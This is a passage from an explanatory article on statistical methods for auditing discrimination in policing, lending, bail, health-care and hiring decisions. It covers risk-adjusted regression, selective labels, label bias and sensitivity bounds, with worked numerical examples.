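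Among pedestrians with the same true risk, the odds of being frisked were still 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people. The rule did not use race, but it produced a disparity because it relied on signs that have little to do with weapons.

Jung and colleagues next took a sample of 100,000 of these records, hid the true risks and ran both regressions. The all-covariate regression gave similar frisk rates for all three groups, which is correct for disparate treatment but misses the disparate impact entirely. The risk-adjusted regression gave estimates very close to the true ratios. In a similar exercise with 100 artificial datasets, they found that estimates from the later version's linear regression were also close, with small errors in both directions.

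The simulation is a favourable test because its recorded variables contain nearly everything that determines frisks and weapons, whereas real records may not. It still settles how to interpret a positive result. In the real data, Jung and colleagues consider the all-covariate ratio of 1.2 suggestive of disparate treatment. The difference between 1.2 and 2 could arise without any use of race.

### When a straight line misleads

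The linear version can give badly wrong results when software applies a cutoff. For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, W and B, and approve everyone whose chance of repaying is at least 0.5.

| Group | R | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.8 | 500 | 500 |
| W | 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| B | 0.5 | 200 | 200 |
| B | 0.2 | 800 | 0 |

The rule is the same for everyone, and the auditor knows each applicant's true R. Even so, a regression of approval on group and R finds a gap of 29 percentage points against group B. A formula in the supplement by Jung and colleagues shows where it comes from. The estimated gap is

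β = (difference in approval rates) − γ × (difference in average risk)

where γ, the slope of the line, is the covariance of approval and risk within the groups divided by the variance of risk within the groups. The lender approves everyone in W, so approval there does not vary with risk and the covariance is zero. In B it is 0.048. The variances are 0.0225 in W and 0.0144 in B. Because the groups are the same size, the slope is

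γ = 0.048 / (0.0225 + 0.0144) = 1.30

The lender approves 20% of B and 100% of W, and their average risks are 0.26 and 0.65, so

β = −0.80 − 1.30 × (0.26 − 0.65) = −0.29

Within B, approval rises from 0% to 100% as R goes from 0.2 to 0.5, a slope of 3.3. Within W, it does not rise. The regression fits a single slope between these two, which is too flat to explain why the lender approves so few of B. It therefore attributes the rest of the gap in approval to group membership.

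Matching on R removes the error. The only risk at which both groups have applicants is 0.5, and the lender approves everyone there, so the gap is zero. A regression with a separate level for each value of R gives the same result. But this comparison uses only 700 of the 2,000 applicants. It can't show how the lender would treat a member of W with a risk of 0.2, because there are none. An auditor should therefore report how many applicants the comparison covers.

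In New York, Jung and colleagues got similar odds ratios with a straight line in the log-odds, with ten bands of risk and with a smooth curve, and frisk rates rose only gradually with risk. Decisions by software that applies a fixed cutoff to a score are much harder to describe with a line, because the approval rate jumps at the cutoff. Using the log-odds doesn't solve this, because they are infinite where the lender approves everybody or nobody. In practice, an auditor's estimates of risk differ somewhat from the software's own score, which blurs the jump without removing it.

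An auditor of such a system should plot each group's approval rate against estimated risk before fitting any model, then compare the rates within narrow risk bands. The bands have to be narrowest near the cutoff. In the example, a band from 0.2 to 0.5 would combine all of B with the weaker half of W and produce an 80-point gap.

### Should the risk model include the protected attribute?

Jung and colleagues include sex and race in the risk estimate because an estimate without them can be systematically wrong for one group, as with women's risk of reoffending. Grossman and colleagues add that race may stand in for legitimate factors missing from the records, such as a person's economic circumstances. They also give the main argument against including race, which is that any difference in risk that race predicts then counts as a justification, so the model can hide disparate treatment, especially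 statistical discrimination.

The three lenders from the earlier income-band example show how much including group in the model can change the measured approval gap. If the model includes group, the auditor uses separate repayment rates for each group, and the groups overlap at repayment rates of 82% and 88%. If it doesn't, the auditor uses one repayment rate for each income band. The table shows the average approval gap at equal estimated risk, calculated as group 1's approval rate minus group 0's.

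| Lender | Group in the risk model | Group left out |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts from income and group, one 85% cutoff | 0 | −25 points |
| Same predictions, but demands 90% from group 1 | −50 points | −50 points |
| Predicts from income alone, one 85% cutoff | +50 points | 0 |

When the utility estimate includes group membership, the statistical discriminator passes the audit, but the lender that never looks at the group shows a large gap in favour of group 1. When the estimate leaves group membership out, the statistical discriminator fails and the lender that never looks at the group passes. Only the lender with the prejudiced cutoff fails in both cases.

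Including the group in the risk estimate therefore tests for a double standard among people with the same best available estimate of risk. Leaving it out comes closer to testing whether the system uses the group, but it isn't a reliable test. The gap in the last row is zero only because income is both the lender's only input and the auditor's only control. If the lender had also deducted points for a harmless variable that is more common in group 1, the audit would show a gap even though the lender didn't use the group. Where the group can be inferred from the other inputs, removing the group field changes little.

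That seems to have been the situation in the policing data, or else race added little to the prediction. Jung and colleagues report that New York risk estimates were essentially the same with and without race, and Grossman and colleagues found similar results in California when they dropped race and gender. An auditor can easily run both versions. If the results differ, as they do for two of the lenders here, the system's treatment of the group depends on what group membership predicts, and someone has to decide whether the law allows that prediction.

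### Aims other than risk

The chance of repayment measures the value of a loan only if all loans have the same terms. The hypothetical lender still loses $850 if an applicant defaults. If the applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, the lender would make $30 on average by charging $250 in interest (0.8 × $250 − 0.2 × $850), but would lose $50 on average at the usual $150. If one group tends to ask for the more profitable kind of loan, a comparison at equal R will show a gap that profit explains. The auditor can avoid this by controlling for the expected profit from each applicant instead of R.

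Other aims are harder to quantify. Jung and colleagues give the example of police who value finding a weapon near a school more than finding one elsewhere. When the difference can't be quantified, the researchers suggest adding the relevant factor to the regression as a second control alongside risk. They did this for New York, where police might argue that frisking low-risk people deters crime in dangerous neighbourhoods. Controlling for the precinct and type of location, such as public housing or transport, lowered the odds ratio for Hispanic people from 1.9 to 1.6 and left the ratio for Black people at 2.0.

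In the supplement to the later version, Jung and colleagues divided the city's 76 precincts into three sets by the racial make-up of the people stopped, and ran the analysis in each. The disparities were similar, though less robust to errors in the risk estimates.

Each such control brings back some included-variable bias. Precinct is only partly related to any legitimate aim of policing, but the regression adjusts for all of the disparity associated with it. A lender that proposes an extra control should therefore have to name the aim, show that it pursued that aim when the system was built, and explain why the control measures it. The report should include the risk-adjusted estimates with and without the extra control.

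### When the direction of the gap depends on risk

A single coefficient can hide gaps that run in opposite directions at different levels of risk. In New York, officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white ones at every level of risk, so any way of averaging across those levels leads to the same conclusion. But they frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians when risk was low, and less often when it was high.

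When the groups' curves cross, the result depends on how much weight each risk level gets. Suppose a lender favours group 1 by 20 points among applicants with an 80% chance of repaying, and group 0 by 20 points among those with a 95% chance. If 70% of all applicants are in the higher-risk category, the average gap is 8 points in favour of group 1. If 30% are, it is 8 points in favour of group 0. Jung and colleagues point out that when one group is mostly low-risk and the other mostly high-risk, most members of each group could correctly complain that they are treated more harshly than people of equal risk in the other group. Jung and colleagues know of no answer to this in disparate-impact law.

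The two groups' approval curves can realistically cross when software makes the decisions. When a score is less accurate for one group, approval depends less on true risk in that group, so its lowest-risk applicants are approved less often than equally risky applicants in the other group, and its highest-risk applicants are approved more often. These differences can offset each other, so the average gap may be near zero even when the system rejects many low-risk applicants from one group.

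### Holding the actual outcome constant

Economists have proposed a different comparison, between people who would in fact turn out the same. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull ask whether judges release white and Black defendants at the same rate when the defendants would behave the same way after release. Jung and colleagues place work on systemic discrimination by Bohren, Hull and Imas in the same family. The measure for bail is a weighted average of two gaps in release rates:

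Δ = (1 − μ)(T₀ − T₁) + μ(F₀ − F₁)

T is the share released among defendants who would commit no misconduct, and F is the share released among those who would. The subscripts mark the groups, and μ is what the overall misconduct rate would be if judges released everyone. A positive Δ means that judges release group 1 less often than group 0, given the same conduct.

The appeal of this standard is clearest when a lender knows much more about one group. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 would repay. In group 0, the lender can tell from its data exactly who would repay. In group 1 it can't, so it gives every applicant an estimated 80% chance of repaying. With an 85% cutoff, the lender approves all 80 reliable applicants in group 0 and nobody in group 1. Risk-adjusted regression detects no disparity, because no two applicants from different groups have the same estimated risk.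 Holding the actual outcome constant shows that the lender approves everyone who would repay in group 0 and none of those who would repay in group 1.

Grossman and colleagues object that decision makers who do the best possible job also fail the measure. In their example, each of two groups has 100 defendants. Low-risk defendants have a 10% chance of misconduct and high-risk defendants a 40% chance, and the judge can tell them apart without using race. The judge releases all low-risk defendants and detains all high-risk defendants.

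| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk defendants | 30 | 40 |
| Would commit no misconduct | 81 | 78 |
| Of these, released | 63 (78%) | 54 (69%) |
| Would commit misconduct | 19 | 22 |
| Of these, released | 7 (37%) | 6 (27%) |

The overall misconduct rate is 41 out of 200, and the weighted gap is about 9 percentage points against group 2. Among defendants of equal risk, the gap is zero. The error rates differ because more of group 2's harmless defendants looked dangerous on the evidence, which is another case of infra-marginality. Grossman and colleagues argue that the judge could reduce the gap only by detaining low-risk people or releasing high-risk ones.

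That is true if the judge's information is fixed. But a lender can often buy better information, such as rent payment records, and approve more of group 1's reliable applicants without accepting more risk. The choice between the two standards therefore depends partly on whether a decision maker should be responsible for the quality of its data. Risk adjustment takes the data as given and tests whether the lender used them evenly. A comparison at equal outcomes also detects whether the data are better for one group, but it doesn't separate this from differences in risk for which the lender may bear no responsibility.

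The legal scholar Deborah Hellman suggests as a compromise that a gap in error rates be treated only as a reason to investigate further. Grossman and colleagues reply that a gap in approval rates already serves this purpose, and that judges and juries readily understand why it might have an innocent explanation, whereas few people without statistical training would see why a gap in error rates might have one.

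The choice of measure matters less when the groups have similar spreads of risk. Grossman and colleagues applied both measures to police searches in California and found that they broadly agreed. At the Fairfield Police Department, where the groups' risk distributions differed markedly, risk-adjusted regression indicated unjustified searches of Hispanic drivers, but the other measure did not.

For the hypothetical lenders, the weighted comparison of people with the same actual outcome gives a gap (group 1 minus group 0) of −24 points for the statistical discriminator, −49 for the lender that demands 90% from group 1, and +1 for the lender that uses income alone. In this case the results match the law of disparate treatment. They do not in the bail example, where the measure flags a judge who ignores group membership.

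### Comparing the system with a better policy

All the comparisons so far test for differences between groups, so a lender that approved applicants at random would pass them all. But a poor decision rule can burden one group more even when it treats people of equal risk alike. In New York, officers frisked more than 40% of even the people least likely to be armed. Jung and colleagues note that police could have found as many weapons with far fewer frisks by frisking only the riskiest people, and that the largest reduction would have been among minorities.

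Grossman and colleagues turn this into a test. The analyst estimates everyone's risk and applies one cutoff to all, set so that the new policy achieves at least as much as the old one. If the groups' decision rates are closer together under the new policy, some of the existing disparity was avoidable. In one illustration, police search 25% of Black drivers and 10% of white drivers, a ratio of 2.5. If they instead searched every driver with more than a 10% chance of carrying contraband, they would find just as much while searching 20% of Black drivers and 15% of white drivers, a ratio of 1.33.

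They applied this test and risk-adjusted regression to about 1.5 million California stops from 2022. Officers made discretionary searches of 20% of the Black people they stopped, 15% of the Hispanic people and 9% of the white people. At most of the ten largest agencies, officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated risk. Most of these agencies could also have used a different search policy to find at least as much contraband with no more searches and a smaller racial disparity.

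A police officer can't run a complicated model at the roadside, so Grossman and colleagues restricted the alternatives to rules an officer could apply by adding two small whole numbers and comparing the total with a local cutoff. A lender that already uses software has less need for this restriction, so the alternative can be any model it could realistically run.

Risk adjustment helps determine whether a disparity is justified, while the search for a better policy addresses the last part of the legal test for disparate impact, whether a less harmful alternative exists. An alternative can be better for everyone and still not meet that part of the test. Grossman and colleagues imagine police who search 1% of Black residents and 1% of white residents, using furtive movements as a criterion. Dropping this useless criterion would cut the rates to 0.5% for Black residents and 0.4% for white residents.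 Both groups would be searched less often, but the disparity would grow from zero to 0.1 percentage points, so disparate-impact law does not require the change.

With flexible models and enough attempts, an analyst will often find an alternative that looks better on past data by luck. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal test that guards against this. The analyst first specifies which algorithms are permissible, for instance only those that don't use race, and how large an improvement to look for. The new algorithm must increase accuracy for each group by at least a factor chosen for that group, which can be zero, and reduce the disparity between the groups by at least another chosen factor. For example, suppose the existing system is right for 80% of each group and the disparity is 10 points. To test whether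 the disparity can be halved without reducing accuracy for either group, the analyst looks for a permissible alternative with at least 80% accuracy in both groups and a disparity of no more than 5 points.

The procedure has four stages.

1. Split the data at random into two parts and use one part to find a promising alternative.
2. Compare the alternative with the existing system on the other part, and calculate a p-value for the joint improvement by resampling the data.
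3. Repeat both stages with several new random splits.
4. Conclude that an improvement is possible only if the median p-value is below half the usual threshold, so below 2.5% for a test at the 5% level.

The repetition makes manipulation harder. Without it, an analyst who wanted to embarrass the lender could try many splits and report only the one that made the lender look worst.

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to choose patients for an intensive care-management programme. They found that the disparity could be greatly reduced without loss of accuracy, but they could not establish that accuracy could be substantially improved without increasing the disparity.

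Passing this test does not show that a lender's disparity is necessary. The test starts from the hypothesis that no improvement exists, so a lender can pass because the analyst searched the permissible algorithms badly or had too little data. A successful search is more informative because it produces a specific algorithm that the lender could adopt. The analyst would need the lender's internal records to determine whether it had known of that algorithm and rejected it, and why.

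## When outcomes are missing or measure the wrong thing

A lender has repayment records only for the people it approved. The outcome it records may also not be the one that matters, or may contain more errors for one group than for the other. These problems affect every test based on the records, including outcome tests and risk-adjusted regression, and neither of those methods can correct them.

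### Approved applicants stand in for refused ones

*Testing discrimination in practice* calls the gap in the records the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study determine which outcomes are observed. In Jung and colleagues' formal setup, the analyst receives A × Y instead of the outcome Y. This product equals Y for borrowers and zero for everyone the lender refused, whether or not they would have repaid.

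Let L be an applicant's whole file, and p the share of applicants with that file whom the lender approves. Their chance of repaying a loan is

Pr(Y = 1 | L) = p × Pr(Y = 1 | A = 1, L) + (1 − p) × Pr(Y = 1 | A = 0, L)

The records give p and, if p is above zero, the repayment rate of approved applicants. They don't give the last probability, the chance that refused applicants would have repaid. Risk-adjusted regression assumes this chance is the same as for approved applicants with the same file, an assumption known as ignorability. The auditor also needs overlap, meaning the lender approved at least some people with each kind of file.

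Human decisions often violate ignorability because people act on things they don't write down. Suppose 100 applicants from each group have identical files, and a loan officer interviews them all. Those who explain their finances well have a 90% chance of repaying, and the rest have a 60% chance. The officer approves everyone who explains their finances well, regardless of group.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
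|---|---|---|
| Explain their finances well (approved) | 80 | 60 |
| Explain them badly (refused) | 20 | 40 |
| Repayment rate among borrowers | 90% | 90% |
| True average chance of repaying, all applicants | 84% | 78% |

An auditor who has only the files sees that 90% of borrowers in both groups repay, and estimates that each of the 200 applicants has a 90% chance of repaying. The officer approves 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, so the audit reports a 20-point gap, although the officer treated people with the same answers alike. Jung and colleagues describe the same error in police searches. If officers search people who answer questions suspiciously, a model fitted to those searches overstates the risk of people with similar records whom officers let go.

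Software that decides only from logged inputs can't use information from an unlogged interview. Its decision is A = f(L), so everyone with the same file gets the same decision, and the probability p of a given decision for that file is either one or zero.

- If f(L) = 1, the second half of the formula disappears. The chance of repaying equals the repayment rate of borrowers with that file, which the auditor can estimate from the records.
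- If f(L) = 0, the first half disappears. No one with that file has ever had a loan, so the records contain no direct evidence about them.

Because the system makes the same decision for everyone with the same file, its decisions can't be related to hidden qualities among those people, and ignorability holds automatically. But there is no overlap for any file the system refuses, so the auditor has to estimate those applicants' risk from people with different files.

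This derivation requires the auditor to have every input the software used. If the lender withholds one, such as a score bought from a credit bureau, two applicants who look identical to the auditor may get different decisions for a reason related to repayment, as they did with the loan officer.

### What extrapolation can hide

In the earlier example, the lender that looks only at income refuses the lowest income band and approves the other three. Its borrowers from group 0 repay at 88%, 94% and 98%. A straight line through these rates gives about 83% for the lowest band, close to the true 82%. A model built from decision trees, like the one Jung and colleagues used in New York, doesn't continue a trend beyond the edge of its data, so it would give the lowest band the same 88% as the band above. The lender would appear right to refuse these applicants under the first estimate, but would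 appear to have given up $30 on each of them under the second. An auditor can't tell from the repayment records which estimate is closer, because both models fit the borrowers well.

This was less of a problem in New York because officers frisked people at every level of risk, so the risk model had outcomes throughout the range. When software applies a fixed cutoff, its records contain no outcomes for cases below the cutoff.

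Redlining leaves an even larger gap in the outcome data. If a lender refuses everyone from one neighbourhood, none of its borrowers live there, and a model fitted to those borrowers can't estimate how living there affects repayment. Dropping the neighbourhood variable amounts to assuming that neighbourhood has no effect. The auditor needs evidence from outside the lender's records to tell redlining from a sound reason for avoiding the area, such as the flooding mentioned earlier.

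### Ways to recover missing outcomes

The lender's cleanest solution is to approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that such experiments are rare and raise ethical concerns, although some experimentation is unavoidable when a new system has no past data to learn from. A lender's earliest records may therefore be the most useful.

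If refused applicants have an average 60% chance of repaying, the hypothetical lender loses an average of $250 on each random approval, so 200 approvals cost $50,000. With 100 applicants from each group, the difference in repayment rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the audit could detect only a wide gap. Sampling only applicants with about an 80% chance of repaying would cost $10,000, but the auditor would have no evidence about weaker applicants. In other settings, the main objection is harm to people. A court that released defendants at random would put others at risk, and random searches would burden innocent people.

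A past change in the cutoff can provide similar evidence without a new experiment. If the lender used to approve applicants with scores of 80 or more and now requires 85, the old loans show how often people with scores between 80 and 85 repaid. The economy or the pool of applicants may have changed since then, so the auditor should compare repayment in the two periods among people who would qualify under both rules. Suppose 94% of borrowers with scores above 85 repaid before the change and 91% repaid after it. If 83% of borrowers between 80 and 85 repaid, a reasonable estimate for similar applicants today is 80%. This assumes that repayment fell by the same three points below the new cutoff as above it, and that the lender hasn't changed how it calculates the score.

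Where staff can override the software, some applicants below the cutoff get loans anyway. Because staff choose them, perhaps after an unrecorded conversation, these borrowers don't represent the applicants who were refused. Their repayment rate can still provide an upper limit for that group. If staff pick better risks than chance would, and 84% of the applicants they approve repay, refused applicants with similar files would probably repay less often. The lender needs 85% to break even, so refusing them was probably sound. An auditor should also test the overrides for disparate treatment, since staff may grant them more readily to one group.

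Decision makers of differing leniency help when they see similar cases, like the strict and lenient judges in the earlier example. But even the lenient judge released only 60% of white defendants, so estimating the rearrest rate for all of them requires extrapolation. The rate was 20% among the 500 whom the strict judge released and 23.3% among the lenient judge's 600. If the rate keeps rising in a straight line as judges release more people, it reaches about 37% when they release everyone. If instead each additional defendant has the same 40% risk as the extra 100 whom the lenient judge released, it reaches 30%. The method works best when some decision makers approve nearly everyone, and it doesn't apply to a single piece of software with one fixed cutoff.

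Finally, refused applicants may borrow elsewhere, and an auditor may be able to learn from a credit bureau whether they repaid. But these records cover only people whom another lender approved, possibly after learning something the first lender didn't know. The loans may also have had different terms. *Testing discrimination in practice* points out that a higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default. If refused applicants borrow at higher rates elsewhere, their defaults overstate the risk that the original lender would have taken.

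### Using the system's own score as the risk estimate

An auditor with no good estimate for refused applicants may be tempted to use the lender's score, which covers everyone. If the system compares a score S with a single cutoff s*, approval depends on nothing else:

Pr(A = 1 | S, C) = 1 if S ≥ s*, and 0 otherwise

Comparing cases with the same score S can't reveal a gap between groups, whatever went into the score, because group membership drops out, as it does in a regression that controls for all the system's inputs.

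The lender that demands a 90% chance of repaying from group 1 and 85% from group 0 could exploit this. It could subtract five percentage points from every group 1 applicant's estimated chance of repaying, call the result a score and apply a cutoff of 85 to everyone. Its decisions would stay the same.

| Income band | Group 0: true chance and score | Group 1: true chance | Group 1: score |
|---|---|---|---|
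| Lowest | 82% (refused) | 76% | 71 (refused) |
| Second | 88% (approved) | 82% | 77 (refused) |
| Third | 94% (approved) | 88% | 83 (refused) |
| Top | 98% (approved) | 92% | 87 (approved) |

Among applicants with a true 88% chance of repaying, the lender approves group 0 and refuses group 1. A comparison of scores shows nothing unusual, because the lender refuses applicants with scores of 82 and 83 and approves those with 87 and 88.

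The auditor should therefore estimate how repayment varies with the score separately for each group. This would show that group 1 borrowers with a score of 87 repay 92% of the time, revealing the five-point penalty, at least above the cutoff. An auditor who trains a new model on repayment records can use the same inputs as the lender and even reach similar estimates. The audit is still independent because its estimates come from outcomes rather than the lender's predictions.

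The same circularity can enter through the training data. Some lenders fill in missing outcomes for refused applicants with predictions from an existing score, which is called reject inference. If the auditor treats these predictions as real outcomes, a model trained on them will partly reproduce the score under audit. The auditor should ask which outcomes were observed and remove the rest.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong for one group

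Complete records can still mislead if they measure the wrong thing. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) defines label bias as measurement error in the outcome of interest. Its main example is arrest, which courts use in place of offending because police never learn of many offences.

Police are more likely to detect an offence in some places than in others. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. In another study they cite, the number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after adjusting for actual speeding, which was measured from the movement of mobile phones.

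To see what this does to an audit, let Y be offending and Y* a recorded arrest. If police detect a share d of each group's offences and never arrest an innocent person, then

recorded risk = d × true risk

If d is 50% in both groups, recorded risk is half the true risk for everyone, so people with equal recorded risk still have equal true risk. If d differs between the groups, people in different groups with equal recorded risk have different true risks. Suppose a system detains everyone with a recorded risk of 12% or more.

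| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of offences that police detect | 30% | 50% |
| Recorded risk at the cutoff | 12% | 12% |
| True risk at the cutoff | 40% | 24% |

The system detains group 1 at a much lower true risk. Yet a marginal outcome test finds that 12% of defendants at the cutoff are later arrested in both groups, and risk-adjusted regression finds equal detention rates at equal recorded risk. The threshold test and the robust outcome test also use arrests to compare the cutoffs, so they can't detect this double standard either. More data would not help, because a 40% risk of offending with 30% detection produces the same arrest records as a 24% risk with 50% detection. Unequal detection can also make a system with one cutoff on true risk appear to discriminate.

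Repayment is easier to measure than crime, but the lender can influence it. If staff offer payment holidays mainly to group 0 borrowers in difficulty, more of that group's loans are repaid. If the lender charges group 1 higher interest, more group 1 borrowers default, and the higher default rate then seems to justify refusing the group more often. An auditor should therefore check how the lender priced and managed the loans before using repayment as the standard.

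### Medical costs and medical need

The best-known case of label bias comes from health care. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The extra care was meant for people with complex medical needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' costs. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally sick white patients.

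The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test that used cost as the outcome would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues counted chronic illnesses instead. At the score threshold for automatic selection into the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. If the programme had selected equally sick patients regardless of race, the Black share of automatic selections would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

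This is strong evidence of a disparity in access to care, but not of disparate treatment. A developer could choose cost because billing data are complete and convenient. To show disparate treatment, an auditor would need evidence that someone chose cost, or kept using it, because of its effect on Black patients.

### Why extra predictors can make the estimate worse

Risk-adjusted regression estimates risk from all the information in the file. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this can make the estimates less accurate when the recorded outcome is biased, because a variable that improves predictions of arrest can worsen predictions of offending.

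Suppose people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an average of six offences a year, and police detect half of them in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. One person from each neighbourhood has two arrests from the past year, which suggests about four offences for the first person and eight for the second. If each person's offending next year is likely to be halfway between their past level and the average of six, the first person is expected to commit five offences and the second seven. The expected numbers of arrests are 2.5 and 1.75. A model that predicts arrests and includes the neighbourhood therefore ranks the first person as riskier, although that person is likely to commit fewer offences.

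Their general result gives a condition under which leaving out a variable Z improves predictions of the true outcome. Let X be the other predictors and suppose that the prediction is linear in Z. Leaving out Z helps if, among people with the same X, Z is positively correlated with the recorded outcome but negatively correlated with the true one, or the reverse. An auditor can calculate the correlation with the recorded outcome, but determining the correlation with the true outcome normally requires an assumption about how people really behave.

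Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. They trained one model on age, past arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area, and another on only the first two. Since nobody knew who had really reoffended, they simulated offending under different assumptions about the effect of the area. The model that left out the area predicted offending better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while the model that included it did better when they were sufficiently more likely to.

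The health-care data allowed a more direct test because they included later illnesses as well as costs. One model predicted costs from 150 variables. A smaller model predicted them from 128 variables that described only current health, leaving out past spending and demographic information. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients than the larger one, and more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

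An auditor should estimate risk with and without variables that affect how outcomes get recorded, such as neighbourhood or past spending. Leaving these variables out doesn't fully correct the outcome measure, since the smaller health-care model still predicted costs. If the measured disparity changes a lot between the two estimates, the auditor needs a better outcome measure before drawing a conclusion.

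### Hiring without an agreed outcome

Employers may not agree on what makes a successful hire. They could use sales, supervisors' ratings or how long someone stays, but they have this data only for people they hired. Ratings can also be biased. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) cites evidence that supervisors give Black employees lower performance ratings than white employees.

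Auditors who lack outcome data often compare selection rates, especially with the four-fifths rule, which flags a group selected at less than 80% of another group's rate. If a screener advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 70%, so the screener fails. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* stresses that failing the rule does not legally establish discrimination, and that the rule can flag harmless practices and miss harmful ones. Dong and colleagues note that an employer can also meet a selection-rate target by interviewing weaker candidates from the minority group.

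They suggest a panel of senior recruiters who assess a small sample of candidates in depth and without time pressure. They prefer this to averaging the opinions of many ordinary recruiters, who may share the same bias. To audit human recruiters, they train a model to reproduce past decisions, so that an analyst can compare those decisions with expert assessments of other candidates. When software makes the decisions, the auditor can skip this step and run the system directly on the panel's cases.

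The panel avoids selective labels because it can also assess people the employer rejected. Suppose it gives the same high rating to 100 applicants from each group, and the software advances 70 from group 0 and 55 from group 1. The 15-point gap is slightly over twice its standard error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Whether the gap is unjustified depends on the panel. If the employer values unbroken careers, for example, its senior recruiters may mark down people who took time off to raise children, just as the software does. The auditor should hide names, have two panels rate some of the same files independently, and ask the raters to explain their ratings.

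### Checks an auditor can run

1. *Trace the outcome.* Find out who records it, whether that person knows the applicant's group, and whether staff can change it. Count missing outcomes separately for each group.
2. *Measure the extrapolation.* For each group, calculate the share of applicants whose files resemble those of no borrower. If this is 5% in group 0 and 40% in group 1, the result depends mainly on what the model assumes about group 1.
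3. *Raise the cutoff on paper.* If the real cutoff is 85, fit the risk model only to borrowers with scores above 90, then predict repayment for those between 85 and 90. If the model predicts 87% for group 1 borrowers and only 82% repaid, its estimates below 85 are probably too high as well.
4. *Plant a double standard.* In a copy of the data, refuse group 1 borrowers with scores just above the cutoff, delete their repayment records and repeat the whole audit, including the risk model. An audit that misses this change could miss a real double standard of the same size. The usual cause is a risk estimate that depends too heavily on the lender's score or on extrapolation.
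5. *Try another outcome.* Choose one with different sources of error, such as illness instead of cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome for a small sample if doing so for everyone is too expensive, or simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions if nobody can observe it. The auditor can then report which assumptions would reverse the finding, much as numerical bounds do for errors in the risk estimate.

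## Bounding the error in the risk estimates

When an audit finds that a lender approves group 1 less often than group 0 at equal estimated risk, the gap could result from estimates that overstate how reliably group 1 repays. The lender's records can't rule this out, because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. But an auditor can calculate how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the result. Jung and colleagues have published two methods for this. Their 2019 method models the missing information in some detail, and a later one replaces that model with a single number.

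### A factor missing from the records

The 2019 method adapts one that Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin published in 1983 for checking causal estimates. It assumes that the decision maker saw a factor the records omit, such as whether an applicant explained their finances well, and that each applicant either had this factor or didn't. The auditor chooses how common the factor is in each group (q) and how much it multiplies the odds of approval (a) and of repayment (b); the records determine everything else.

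Suppose 1,000 members of one group have identical files. A loan officer approves 625 of them, and 84% of those borrowers repay. The auditor assumes that half of the applicants had the hidden factor and that it triples both odds, so q = 0.5 and a = b = 3. Let v₀ and v₁ be the chances of approval without and with the factor. They must average out to the observed approval rate:

0.5 × v₀ + 0.5 × v₁ = 0.625

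Because v₁ has three times the odds of v₀, raising one raises the other, and only one pair of values fits: 50% and 75%. The officer therefore approved 250 applicants without the factor and 375 with it, which means that 60% of borrowers had it. Their chances of repaying, w₀ and w₁, must match the observed repayment rate:

0.4 × w₀ + 0.6 × w₁ = 0.84

Again only one pair fits, 75% and 90%. An auditor who ignored the factor would have estimated an 84% chance of repaying for all 1,000 applicants. Under these assumptions, the 375 applicants the officer refused have an average chance of 80%.

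The auditor does this for every kind of file in both groups and then repeats the risk-adjusted regression with the new risks. Each applicant enters the regression twice, once with the factor and once without it, with each version weighted by its probability. The auditor repeats the whole calculation for many values of q, a and b to find the smallest and largest disparity that the hidden factor could produce.

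### Why the cap was an odds ratio of 3

For the New York frisks, Jung and colleagues let q range from 0 to 1 in each racial group, and let a and b range from 1 to 3. Keeping a and b at 1 or above excludes a factor that makes a weapon more likely but a frisk less likely. They assumed that the factor had the same effects on everyone, after preliminary tests showed that letting the effects differ by group changed little.

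They chose the cap of 3 with an experiment on the artificial New York data described earlier, for which they knew the true disparities. They deleted 20 yes-or-no variables about the circumstances of each stop, such as whether the person fitted a description. Police use these details to justify a stop legally, so an analyst without them lacks a lot of relevant information. With a and b capped at 3, the bounds easily contained the true disparities.

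The estimates were close to the truth even before Jung and colleagues added the bounds. A missing factor can distort the result much only if it is fairly common and related to race, risk and the decision. Furtive movements are a poor predictor of who has a weapon, and suspicious objects are a better one but rare. In the real data, officers still frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians of equal risk after the bounds were applied, with or without controls for location.

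The experiment justifies a cap of 3 only if the things officers notice but don't record matter no more than the 20 items on the form. Jung and colleagues mention that an analyst can also set the cap by using the largest effect of any recorded yes-or-no variable, or by estimating the effect of a known missing factor from theory or further investigation.

The model suits decisions made by loan officers better than those made by software that uses only logged inputs. In the second case, the estimates are most likely to be wrong for the kinds of file the software always refuses. The 2019 method can't represent that error, because its calculation for each file starts from the repayment rate of approved applicants with the same file.

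### A single number for the average error

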